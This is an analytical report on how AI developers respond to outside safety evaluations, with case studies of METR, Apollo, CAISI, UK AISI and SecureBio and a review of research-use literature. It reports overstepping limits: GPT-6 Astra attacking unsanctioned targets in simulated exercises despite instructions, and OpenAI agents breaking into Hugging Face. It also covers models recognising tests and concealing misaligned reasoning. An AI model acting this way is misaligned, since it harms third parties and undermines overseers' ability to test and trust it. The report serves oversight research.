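- Anthropic told METR that its experiments on whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and had probably overstated the model's skill. METR worried slightly less about the skill, but slightly more that other experiments in the report had errors nobody had caught.

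Anthropic gave these answers privately and didn't include them in the risk report. Readers can see that METR closed an issue but have to trust METR's judgement that the answer was good enough.

One criticism that has recurred despite these exchanges is that Anthropic's tests might miss a model that conceals its aims. In October 2025, METR objected that Claude Opus 4 could be doing simple misaligned reasoning that it never wrote out. By March 2026, its main disagreement was that Claude Opus 4.6 might recognise tests as artificial, which would weaken the results. In the newer report, Anthropic explicitly claimed that the model had limited ability to reason without writing it out, possibly in answer to the earlier objection. METR agreed with the claim overall but found the evidence for it limited.

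METR also twice asked Anthropic to be clearer about what would change its conclusions. In October it wanted the report to identify the evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out differently. In March it found few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete, and no indication of how much misaligned behaviour would count against Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic had more than three months between the October review and the first version of the newer report, so the repeated criticism is fairly good evidence that it had not fully taken up the point.

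The third recurring criticism concerns staff surveys. Anthropic had relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees to show the limits of what Claude Opus 4.6 could do autonomously. In March, METR doubted that this would reliably catch worrying new abilities. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different document, the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, and again thought that survey results provided little evidence. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

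Anthropic's Risk Report dates from February, and METR published its first criticism of the survey in March. Anthropic may therefore have written the report without knowing of the criticism, so this repetition doesn't show that it ignored METR.

In May, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and reviewed the planned changes too. Its updated assessment, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), still found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

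Anthropic's next Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, could show whether these reviews had a lasting effect. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The change is consistent with METR's doubts about the earlier evidence, but Anthropic could equally have made it because its models had become more capable. METR published a review of the report's misalignment section on 20 October and of its automated research section on 5 November. Readers can check the November review for whether Anthropic enlarged the survey or found better evidence.

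OpenAI reran tests and Anthropic supplied missing evidence, but METR had to ask both companies more than once to say which results would change their conclusions. Companies may find it easier to add evidence than to make a commitment that limits their discretion later, though this pattern comes from only one evaluator's work with two developers.

### UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI reported on 28 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations. OpenAI almost certainly had the main results before it began to roll out the model on 3 September, because the system card it published that day included a summary of them. OpenAI has revised the card several times since, but the change log lists no later addition of these results. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* also discussed them around the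 time of the launch. OpenAI's summary doesn't indicate how long before the release it had the results.

UK AISI based the test on recent incidents in which models had attacked real open-source software projects. It gave Astra a hard cybersecurity exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra could reach, so no real system was at risk. According to the card, Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When UK AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet use more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs.

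UK AISI's own figure for Astra, from later in September, is higher than the 12% in OpenAI's card. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and none for GPT-5.5. Neither account explains the difference. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card, so the later figure may come from a different set of runs.

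OpenAI released the model and published the findings, but in the passage reporting them it mentions no change made as a result. It did extend its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use in which Astra can operate tools, and this might catch attacks of this kind. There is little basis for crediting the monitoring to UK AISI's results, however. OpenAI says that its experience of using Astra internally shaped this safeguard, and it had described similar internal monitoring in an earlier post, where it referred to government testing as still planned.

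OpenAI wrote in the card's opening summary that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In one of OpenAI's own tests, which planted forbidden targets among extremely difficult tasks, Sol attacked the targets in 55.4% of attempts and Astra in none. In UK AISI's September figures, Astra did worse than Sol. Both results could be right, because the tests place the models in different situations, but the summary doesn't mention that an outside test had found such violations.

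OpenAI may not have known about the reversed order when it released the model, since its summary of UK AISI's findings doesn't compare Astra with Sol. On 9 September it added a warning that finding no failures in its own tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI didn't say what prompted the warning, but adding it could be a small instance of conceptual use.

OpenAI also had reasons not to treat the findings as decisive. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and if it attacked only targets it correctly took to be fake, the test would be much weaker evidence about its behaviour in the real world. The card acknowledges this but adds that in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of scope. UK AISI had also switched off the filters that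 OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks. A developer could reasonably release a model with its safeguards on despite such a result, but outsiders would need to see the developer's reasoning to judge the decision.

UK AISI's December 2026 results don't show whether OpenAI has dealt with the problem. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, again with safeguards off. The attack was the assigned task, so the test measured the models' ability and not their willingness to stay within bounds. The visible response came from outside OpenAI, when the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the network's security, told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

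### Why public cases are a biased sample

These cases aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often developers act on findings. Developers and evaluators both have reason to publicise findings that developers acted on. Evaluators, in particular, have to convince funders and future partners that their work matters. Neither has much to gain from describing a recommendation that the developer didn't follow, and evaluators who do so might worry about losing future access.

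An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose developers act on 40 of 100 findings and set the other 60 aside. If the public hears about 60% of the findings that developers acted on but only 10% of the rest, it hears about 24 of the first kind and 6 of the second. Uptake then appears to be 80% (24 of 30) when it is actually 40%. The size of the error depends on the two disclosure rates, which outsiders don't know.

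Confidentiality probably lowers the second rate. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. The contracts require assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing research based on confidential material, and one excerpt also treats the assessor's own work and the terms of the agreement as confidential. OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it let METR criticise OpenAI's secrecy about thresholds. Even so, an assessor bound by these terms would generally need OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI had rejected its advice.

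The same terms may cause the public record to understate what evaluations achieve in some of the most serious cases. Results from a model that OpenAI hasn't released count as confidential, so an evaluator whose findings persuaded the company to abandon a model might not be free to tell anyone for years. One of the excerpts ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets.

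Developers sometimes publish embarrassing findings. Anthropic disclosed Apollo's advice against deployment, and OpenAI published UK AISI's results on the day it released the model. But the five cases involve only these two companies, which both work regularly with outside evaluators and publish long safety documents, so the cases are poor evidence about developers that do neither.

### Which fixes an outsider has verified

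Evaluators verified developers' responses most fully when those responses were documents. METR could read OpenAI's paper or Anthropic's revised report and check whether the company had addressed its points. To verify a change to a model or product, an evaluator needs renewed access and time to retest, which only UK AISI's work on biological safeguards clearly included. For Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent, the public must rely on the developers' statements that the fixes worked.

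| Case | What the evaluator examined | When the developer had the result | What the developer did | Who says so | Whether the evaluator checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and gpt-oss, 2025 | OpenAI's worst-case training experiments | Before release | Adopted 9 of 17 recommendations by its own count, 8 by METR's | OpenAI and METR | Yes, by reading the published paper |
| Apollo and Claude Opus 4, 2025 | An early snapshot of the model | Before release | Changed the training and released a later version | Anthropic | No |
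| CAISI and ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Security of the product | After release | Fixed two flaws within one business day | OpenAI | No public retest |
| UK AISI and OpenAI, 2025 (same case) | Safeguards against biological misuse | Over several months of joint work | Fixed some of the reported weaknesses | OpenAI | Yes, by attacking strengthened versions |
| METR and Anthropic's risk reports, 2025–26 | Written arguments that risk is low | After the models' release, in the first three reviews | Revised reports and supplied evidence, but some criticisms recurred | METR | Yes, by reading revised versions |
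| UK AISI and GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | The model's behaviour in simulated cyber exercises | Almost certainly before release | Released the model and published the findings, without naming a fix alongside them | OpenAI | No named fix to check |

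## What evaluators and developers say about why findings go unused

Developers seldom publish their reasons for leaving a finding unused. The seven reasons available come from interviews, evaluators' own reports and an industry paper. Some are practical obstacles that better planning could remove. In other cases, the developer understands the finding but doesn't want to accept the downsides of acting on it.

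### Two interview studies and an industry report

*Under the radar?* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, draws on a literature review and interviews with 16 experts from model developers, evaluation companies, universities and civil society groups, held between January and April 2024. Interviewees said developers had responded to evaluations, or could respond, by changing the training, adding safeguards, delaying a release, or restricting who can use the model. Several mentioned that OpenAI had delayed GPT-4 to test it and add safeguards. The institute still concluded that results pointing to serious risks rarely slowed development or release by much.

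These interviews predate most current testing arrangements, so they are best read as history. The institute's notes show how many people made each point, and some of the most damaging claims came from only one person each. For example, one interviewee accused some companies of wilful ignorance, meaning that they avoided evaluations to escape accountability if flaws later came to light.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* includes ten interviews, each 45 to 90 minutes long, conducted in September 2025 with people at commercial and non-profit developers who were directly involved in building, evaluating or governing models. They discussed why developers do or don't evaluate social impacts, such as bias and environmental harm, and publish the results. The paper's dataset excludes reports by UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research because those deal with other risks, such as biosecurity. The interviews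 are therefore good evidence about developers' incentives, but only indirect evidence about what developers do with outside reports on dangerous capabilities.

The main source for the developers' side is the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). The Forum is an industry body of frontier model developers, and its report describes practices that its members use or are considering. The report divides outside assessments by purpose. In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's own tests and reasoning. In robustness work, the assessor applies different methods, including attacks on safeguards. In supplementation, the assessor provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

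The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but can't replace it. Its list of what makes an assessment useful suggests what its members find lacking, though the Forum doesn't set out to explain why findings go unused. It also sorts assessments by purpose, which matters for counting uptake. If a developer hires an assessor to confirm its conclusions and the assessor agrees, the developer has used the result even though nothing changes.

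### Results that arrive late

A developer that receives a result shortly before a release can still adjust a filter, limit access or add a warning to the system card, but it can't retrain the model without moving the release date, which it may already have promised to customers. Two of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees said results were sometimes redundant by the time the evaluators had finished.

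Some evaluators publish how long they had to test a model. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, had access to two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, or six weekdays. OpenAI released the model on 23 April, so it had two weeks to respond after SecureBio's access ended. That is enough time to change a filter but probably not to do much new training.

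SecureBio had even less time with GPT-6 Astra. Huo reports that OpenAI agreed to five business days and that SecureBio, which had already narrowed its assessment, received four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum (an association of evaluators), an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. If SecureBio had spent 20 weekdays evaluating GPT-5.5, starting on 2 April, it would have finished on 29 April, six days after the release.

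Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told Huo that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. In July 2026, testers interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often shared one access point with other testers and soon reached its usage limits, which further reduced the testing they could do.

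Two longer or earlier engagements in 2025 led to more visible changes by OpenAI. UK AISI and OpenAI worked on biological safeguards from May to August, and METR commented on the gpt-oss experiments before OpenAI ran them. Both involved a different kind of work from SecureBio's tests, so their length or timing may not explain the difference in results.

Short access periods clearly limit what an evaluator can find. There is weaker evidence that they cause developers to ignore findings, because a developer can act on a late finding after release, as OpenAI did with CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent. Lateness does the most harm when only new training would fix the problem, or when the developer has published the model's weights and can't recall them.

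### Tests of a different version

Developers often continue to train a model after the evaluator finishes testing it. The evaluator may also test the model with different tools or filter settings from those customers get. When a test finds a problem, the developer can reply that the released version no longer behaves that way, or that a filter would catch it. Anthropic answered Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4 by pointing to the model's later training, and OpenAI could point to the disabled filters in UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra.

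SecureBio's reports show how much an evaluator depends on the developer here. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's filter for biological content disabled. For its next assessment, it had several checkpoints, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for the one "stated to be the representative launch candidate." SecureBio presumably had to rely on OpenAI to identify that checkpoint correctly.

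In SecureBio's refusal test, this checkpoint refused 66% of high-risk prompts and responded correctly to 99% of safe ones. The best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts, but they combine trained refusals with safeguards outside the model. A developer could fairly ask which safeguards were active during the test before treating 66% as a failure.

To deal with this, SecureBio asks for a snapshot as close as possible to the version customers will use, and another without filters or safety training. The unprotected snapshot indicates what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. SecureBio also discloses which configurations it had for each test.

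Evaluators and developers don't fully agree about which version of a model is most important to test. The Frontier Model Forum considers open-ended external testing most valuable on models that are deployed or about to be, because a flaw in an early checkpoint may disappear during development. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, argues that evaluators shouldn't wait for the release, because a misaligned model could cause harm inside the company during training. He is right about risks that arise before release, but the Forum's advice suits risks to customers.

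A finding about an old version can remain useful. OpenAI reports that it checks Astra against jailbreaks from previous testing periods, so a weakness found in one model can become a standard test for the next. The objection that an evaluator tested the wrong version is often sound, but a list of the changes and a day of retesting could often resolve it.

### Doubts about the method, and duplicated work

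The Frontier Model Forum writes that outside evaluators' methods vary in quality and coverage. Few people combine skill in drawing out a model's abilities with deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity. Evaluators also have no technical standards for these tests, so they design them differently and developers can't easily compare the results. Eight of the 16 people the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed linked the difficulty of acting on evaluations to this lack of standards. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also finds that inconsistent reporting makes results hard to compare.

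An engineer may accept a result and still not know what to change. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, reported on a 2024 workshop where Rumman Chowdhury compared AI evaluation with software testing. She said that AI systems are probabilistic and that it is hard to identify the mechanism behind a harmful output, which makes the harm hard to mitigate.

Evaluators share many of these doubts. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told Huo that it is very hard to ensure that results are informative outside the test's specific settings. More convincing tests can also be expensive. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that this would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market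 where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

An external finding may also lead to no further change because the developer's staff have already found the same weakness. The Forum suggests giving people who test safeguards by attacking them a list of known vulnerabilities so that they don't waste effort finding them again. But it also recommends repeating important tests, particularly when a result is surprising or close to a threshold, because this often exposes scoring errors or a model's sensitivity to small changes in wording. A duplicate finding can therefore make a developer more confident that a problem is real, which is a form of conceptual use.

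Poor methods plausibly explain why some findings go unused, but the Forum describes no case in which a member rejected a finding for that reason. Its members also have an interest in deciding what counts as a good method. A developer that doubts a result could write down its objections so that the evaluator could answer them or improve the test.

### No threshold and no owner

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model's score on a test of weapons knowledge has risen from 60% to 75%. Unless the company decided beforehand what 75% would mean, somebody has to interpret the result as a release approaches. One of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees said that many companies ran evaluations without a clear goal or a set of acceptable results, so the response depended on executives' judgement.

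Six interviewees mentioned the difficulty of setting safety thresholds. They did not agree on whether anyone could overcome it. Six doubted that anybody would ever define meaningful evaluations and thresholds, especially outside a specific use, while three thought it achievable with enough research and the right processes. (The institute's notes list one person in both groups.)

Findings also need someone with the authority to act on them. According to Princeton CITP, a speaker at the 2024 workshop described a gap between people who find a problem and people who can fix it. The Ada Lovelace Institute heard that it was often unclear who was responsible even for requiring evaluations.

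Published documents support this explanation better than most of the others. Safety frameworks often leave thresholds vague, and OpenAI told METR that it had thresholds for gpt-oss but didn't share them. Vague thresholds might be a temporary result of immature science, but they also leave companies free to decide later, so developers have some reason to keep them vague.

Evaluators contribute to findings going unused when they report a score without recommending what the developer should do. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht observed that evaluators rarely gave concrete recommendations on whether or how to deploy a model. Apollo's later advice against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 is an exception.

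Governments have begun to address the problem of unused findings. In July 2026, UK AISI described the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), new guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. In that account, UK AISI advises evaluators to state which decision their work will inform, who will make it, and which result would change the next step.

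Developers can choose to attach consequences to test results. For Astra, OpenAI describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", meaning a model has to pass before the company's staff can use it. The process is OpenAI's own, and an outside evaluator's result would need a similar role in it to block use in the same way.

### What each side keeps from the other

An evaluator that doesn't know what the developer has already tested, or which decisions are still open, has to guess what would be useful. It may spend a week of its limited time confirming something everybody at the company already knows. CAISI had already studied ChatGPT Agent during early access, and that knowledge probably helped it find its attack on the system.

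*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* measures some of what secrecy prevents outsiders from evaluating. Outsiders' evaluations were more detailed than developers' own reports, averaging 2.64 compared with 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 3. But outsiders published almost nothing on the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content, because developers hold most of the evidence.

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary and protecting trade secrets such as training data and model weights. One of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees described a less defensible motive, saying that companies were often reluctant to document how they ran evaluations because they feared liability.

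Evaluators also withhold details to protect their tests. SecureBio reports overall scores so that developers can't identify particular tasks and train their models to pass them. It withholds the solutions to the private tests it runs for developers. This secrecy makes the results less useful for fixing a model, because the developer learns that the model is dangerously good at virology but not which tasks it solved.

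Telling evaluators too much about what the developer wants also carries a risk. Outsiders are valuable partly because they can notice problems that nobody inside is looking for, and an evaluator that designs every test around the developer's questions may lose that ability. It would make sense for developers to share known weaknesses and upcoming decisions while leaving evaluators some time for their own questions.

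### The cost of acting

Fixing a serious flaw can delay a product and give competitors an advantage. An employee of an AI developer told the Ada Lovelace Institute that pressure to release models quickly made it harder to push back and take evaluations seriously. Another interviewee saw no strong incentive for companies to run evaluations or act on them without a legal requirement or market pressure.

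In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, an interviewee from a commercial developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Interviewees also said that companies test intensively for offensive content because they worry about their reputations. Bias received less attention, and one interviewee said that in the political climate of the time "it's something we downplay."

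The most telling evidence is that developers' reporting on environmental costs became much less detailed after the third quarter of 2023. A lack of methods can't explain this, because companies had already reported these costs more fully. One interviewee's explanation was that companies didn't want to make themselves look bad. Still, a company that stops publishing emissions figures might fix a jailbreak promptly, since a successful attack would also make it look bad.

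*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates how such incentives could affect developers. The simulation includes six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, a news outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. In each of 40 monthly rounds, the companies divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. The evaluator publishes benchmark scores, which influence where customers and funders put their money.

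Each benchmark score combines six abilities, including coding, reasoning and safety. The simulated companies can't see how much each ability counts, but they learn which investments raise their scores. On average, the benchmarks give reasoning and coding more weight than customers' needs would justify. Late in a run, they also give safety too little weight, so a company that follows its scores invests in the wrong mix of abilities.

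In a simulation, Dave and colleagues measure the gap between a company's published score on each benchmark and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs that benchmark best matches. Hiding the test questions and their weights narrowed the gap on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, which suggests that changing a test can have unexpected effects once companies adapt to it. But the researchers assumed the mismatch between benchmarks and needs, and they describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, so it is not evidence that real developers ignore safety findings.

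Developers do sometimes delay valuable work when they consider the danger serious enough. In 2026 OpenAI held back a large training run until 28 August, after it had introduced new safety requirements. Some weeks earlier, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But a public security breach creates far more pressure than an evaluator's confidential report.

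Commercial pressure affects evaluators too. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." METR has disclosed that receiving access to unreleased models and some free computing power encourages a cordial relationship with developers. An evaluator that depends on such access might soften a recommendation or accept a short deadline. It can still criticise developers, as METR has publicly done with both OpenAI and Anthropic, but outsiders can't see what it held back.

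### Models that recognise tests

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users, so a good result gives little reassurance. A bad result is also less convincing, because a model that treats the situation as fake might do things it would otherwise avoid. A developer can discount either result on the grounds that the model recognised the test.

Chan told Axios that models are increasingly cheating and recognizing when they are being evaluated. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in an open statement that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. The problem has already affected results, including Apollo's and UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra and METR's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

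The possibility that a model recognizes a test casts doubt mostly on findings about how the model chooses to behave. If an attacker gets accurate instructions for making a pathogen, the safeguard has failed whether or not the model thought it was being tested. Even for behavioral findings, Mallen thinks the evidence is fairly strong that current models aren't gaming their tasks to pursue a very long-term goal. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told Huo that evaluations remain among the industry's best evidence about safety.

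A developer can reasonably ask for further tests when a model's written reasoning identifies the task as a possible evaluation, but it would be less reasonable to accept a favourable result under the same conditions without comment. If a company discounts only the unfavourable results, both its incentives and its scientific methods are flawed.

### What better communication could remove

One way to tell a misunderstanding from a conflict of interest is to ask whether the developer would still leave the finding unused after fully understanding it. If so, another meeting or a clearer report won't help much.

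| Reason | What better communication could do | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| The result arrives late | Let evaluators prepare for a known date | The developer still decides how long they get |
| The evaluator tested another version | Identify the differences and arrange a short retest | Some uncertainty about later changes |
| The developer doubts or duplicates the work | Settle methods and share known flaws beforehand | Weak standards and costly tests |
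| Nothing ties the result to an action | Agree on a threshold and an owner in advance | The developer's interest in keeping its discretion |
| Each side keeps secrets | Tell evaluators which decisions are open | Trade secrets, liability and the need to protect tests |
| Acting is expensive | Make the size of the risk clearer | The conflict of interest itself |
| The model recognises the test | Share the model's reasoning | An unsolved scientific problem |

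Testing the wrong version and duplicating work are the easiest problems to fix because they hurt both sides. Timing is harder to fix. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five days with Astra but provided four. SecureBio had helped write a 20-day standard and almost certainly mentioned it, so OpenAI probably knew what evaluators need, though it may have had good reasons to hurry. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Huo that companies have all the bargaining power and that only legal mandates would change this.

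Clear communication may still help somewhat when the main obstacle is cost. A vague warning is easy to dismiss in a meeting about a release date. A report that identifies the flaw, demonstrates it and proposes a cheap fix gives staff who want to act a stronger case and makes a decision not to act harder to justify later.

### The charge that evaluations serve public relations

Some critics think that developers welcome evaluations mainly for the publicity. Leicht, writing when OpenAI's o1 was new, argued that a finding that a model can scheme or help with hacking also advertises how capable it is, and that developers can promote such findings through their system cards and the access they give. He warned that evaluations might come to look like part of a "carefully calibrated PR system" run by the companies.

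Leicht also worries that if companies repeatedly publish alarming results and release the models anyway, people will get used to it. Opponents of regulation could later point out that evaluators raised concerns about o1, that OpenAI released it, and that nothing terrible happened. He concludes that greater use of evaluations under voluntary arrangements might even make things worse.

Others make the argument more harshly, saying that donors and taxpayers pay for testing that benefits wealthy companies, and that the public has to prove a model is dangerous when the developer should have to prove it is safe.

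The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews give some support to the charge that evaluations mainly serve publicity. One interviewee worried that companies could choose the evaluators they expected to be most favourable, and another that companies could control what evaluators published. But publicity can't be the whole explanation. A company gains little publicity from choosing to fix a vulnerability privately, and Anthropic's disclosure that Apollo had advised against deploying a model was not good publicity. A single evaluation can also both lead to a fix and improve the company's image. Judging whether publicity is the main purpose would require knowing how many findings developers acted on, which nobody outside the companies knows.

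The main defence of voluntary testing is that it builds skills, tools and organisations that make it much easier for a legislature to require independent tests later. For example, SecureBio belongs to a consortium, led by the non-profit FAR.AI, that won a contract to help the European Commission monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under the EU's AI Act. Over three years, SecureBio will adapt existing tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, to the Commission's assessment framework and develop new ones.

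The contract shows that expertise from voluntary testing can move into public regulation. Leicht's concern about credibility remains, because regulators could take over good tests whose results the public has learned to ignore. He proposes that evaluations end in a recommendation, ranging from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations." A neutral body could make the recommendation instead of the evaluator, by combining several evaluators' results. If a developer then released a model against that advice, outsiders could at least see this and later check whether the warning had been justified.

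## What surveys of research use found about contact and partnership

Evaluators and developers might remove some of these obstacles by talking to each other earlier and more often. People who study how governments and health services use research have recommended this for decades. Their evidence comes largely from asking officials and researchers, so it is a better guide to opinions about what helps than to actual effects.

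### Two communities, and the case for regular contact

In 1979 the social scientist Nathan Caplan described researchers and government officials as "two communities" with different aims, languages and timetables. A researcher may want to publish something new that will withstand other researchers' criticism, which may take three years. If an official has to decide by March whether to renew a programme, the official will decide without that research, even if both do their jobs well.

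The Federation of American Scientists' *What the Metascience Community Should Learn From the Federal Evidence Movement* (2026) gives an account, by a former leader of the evidence team at the White House budget office, of what happened after a 2018 law pushed US agencies to evaluate their own programmes. Evaluations routinely finished after the budget decisions they should have informed, and too often the results ended up in reports nobody read. The essay advises researchers to learn the dates of decisions first and to design their questions with the officials who will act on the answers.

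Jonathan Lomas had proposed much the same remedy in 2000, drawing on the work of a Canadian research foundation, and called it "linkage and exchange". He compared researchers and decision-makers to two people assembling a jigsaw in separate rooms, each with half the pieces, and proposed keeping them in contact throughout a study. Before it starts, an official can help choose a question whose answer bears on a real decision. While it runs, the researcher can share early results and find out whether the date of the decision has moved. At the end, the official can help work out what the results mean in practice.

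Caplan's description only partly fits AI evaluation. Evaluators and engineers on a developer's safety team probably share more vocabulary than epidemiologists and ministers do. But evaluators' and developers' timetables clash badly, as SecureBio's four-day test of GPT-6 Astra showed. Their aims can also differ, and contact alone may not change that.

### What officials and researchers say helps

In 2002, Innvær and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of health policymakers, which included 2,041 interviews. The studies mostly covered hypothetical situations or officials' memories of how they had used research in particular cases. Personal contact with researchers was mentioned as helping policymakers use research in 13 of the 24 studies, timely and relevant research also in 13, and summaries with policy recommendations in 11.

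In *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence by policymakers*, Oliver, Innvær and colleagues (2014) updated that review with 145 newer studies. They included studies from any field of public policy, although most still concerned health, and counted how many reported each factor as a barrier or a help.

| Factor | Studies naming it as a barrier | Studies naming it as a help |
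|---|---|---|
| Access to research, and how well researchers disseminate it | 63 | 65 |
| Clarity, relevance and reliability of the findings | 54 | 46 |
| Timing and opportunity | 42 | 24 |
| Policymakers' research skills | 26 | 22 |
| Costs | 25 | 11 |
| Collaboration | 8 | 49 |
| Relationship with policymakers | 8 | 39 |
| Relationship with researchers or information staff | 8 | 37 |
| Legal or legislative support | 5 | 3 |

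About a third of the studies reported that collaboration helped research get used. In their discussion, Oliver and colleagues say that relationships and collaboration were the helpful factor mentioned most often, but access to research ranks first in their own counts. Collaboration ranks first only when combined with other kinds of contact. The review groups these kinds of contact and reports that over two thirds of the studies named something in the group, but the group also includes good timing.

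Oliver and colleagues counted the mentions in the table without weighting them, so a study with a dozen interviews counts as much as a survey of hundreds. The counts also don't measure how much each factor matters, and one that few people mention could make more difference in practice than one that nearly everyone mentions. Legal support hardly appears, for instance, perhaps because few of the people in these studies worked under a legal duty to use evidence. Its low count is therefore a poor argument against the legal mandates that some critics of AI companies want.

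A more serious weakness is that 109 of the 145 studies reported people's perceptions, while only 11 reported observations of what officials did. An official who believes a conversation with a researcher changed her mind may be right, or she may remember it better than the budget meeting that settled the matter. Officials who already like research will also tend to know more researchers, so contact and research use would be correlated even if contact had no effect.

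This literature also relies heavily on researchers' opinions. Academics wrote 137 of the 145 reports, while policymakers helped write three. When a study included both groups, researchers often outnumbered the officials. Nearly all the evidence about officials' shortcomings, such as a poor grasp of research methods, came from studies of perceptions, and half of those recorded researchers' views. Evaluators and developers may be just as partial when they explain why AI findings go unused.

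The studies also agree more than one would expect. People in prisons, transport departments and health ministries, in rich and poor countries, seem to name much the same barriers, though they presumably face different pressures. Oliver and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the researchers used similar methods. Interviewers who ask similar questions will tend to get similar answers.

Most studies also don't clearly define "evidence" or "policy", so "use" is vague too. One official might count a report she found interesting (conceptual use), while another counts only a report that changed a rule (instrumental use). Adding up their answers would combine two different things, as would adding the number of fixes a developer made to the number of warnings its engineers read.

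The Sax Institute, an Australian research organisation, found 115 relevant studies for its review, *Strategies to increase the use of evidence from research*. Of these, 93 were commentaries, opinion surveys or case studies, and 16 described conceptual frameworks. Only 6 tested whether a strategy for increasing the use of research had any effect.

### Which kinds of contact officials found useful

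*Increasing the use of evidence in health policy* reports a survey that is more helpful than most because it separates kinds of contact. In it, 38 policymakers reported their dealings with researchers over the previous 12 months and whether these had been useful. Thirty-three had attended forums where researchers presented findings, but only 12 found this useful. Of the 28 who regularly used researchers as a sounding board for their policy work, 20 found it useful. The proportion was slightly higher, at 14 of 18, for putting a researcher on a policy committee.

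About a third of the people who went to forums valued them, compared with roughly 70% to 80% for the closer kinds of contact. The samples are small, and officials may think more highly of a conversation they arranged themselves. Still, the difference is large, and it makes sense because officials who phone a researcher can ask about the decision they have to make, while a presentation covers what the researcher found interesting.

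A briefing to fifty of a developer's employees resembles the forum. UK AISI's roughly weekly meetings with OpenAI's technical staff in 2025 were closer to the sounding board. If developers are like these officials, regular meetings are a better use of an evaluator's limited time than a large briefing.

The same survey asked researchers about their own work. Of the 41 who answered, 27 said that policymakers or practitioners had used their findings, and 16 said they had potentially important findings that policy hadn't used, so at least two said both. These figures don't give a rate of uptake because the survey counted researchers, and a researcher could be among the 16 even if most of their findings had been used.

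### Reviews of how people use evaluations

An evaluation of a public programme is more like an AI safety test than a study of a disease is, because the evaluator often has to persuade the people whose work is being evaluated. A study of a disease can inform a health ministry without assessing the ministry's own work.

*Current Empirical Research on Evaluation Utilization* (Cousins and Leithwood, 1986) reviewed 65 studies from the previous 15 years on the use of evaluations in education, mental health and social services. It identified 12 factors that influence use, of which six concern how the evaluator carried out the evaluation and six concern the decision-making setting.

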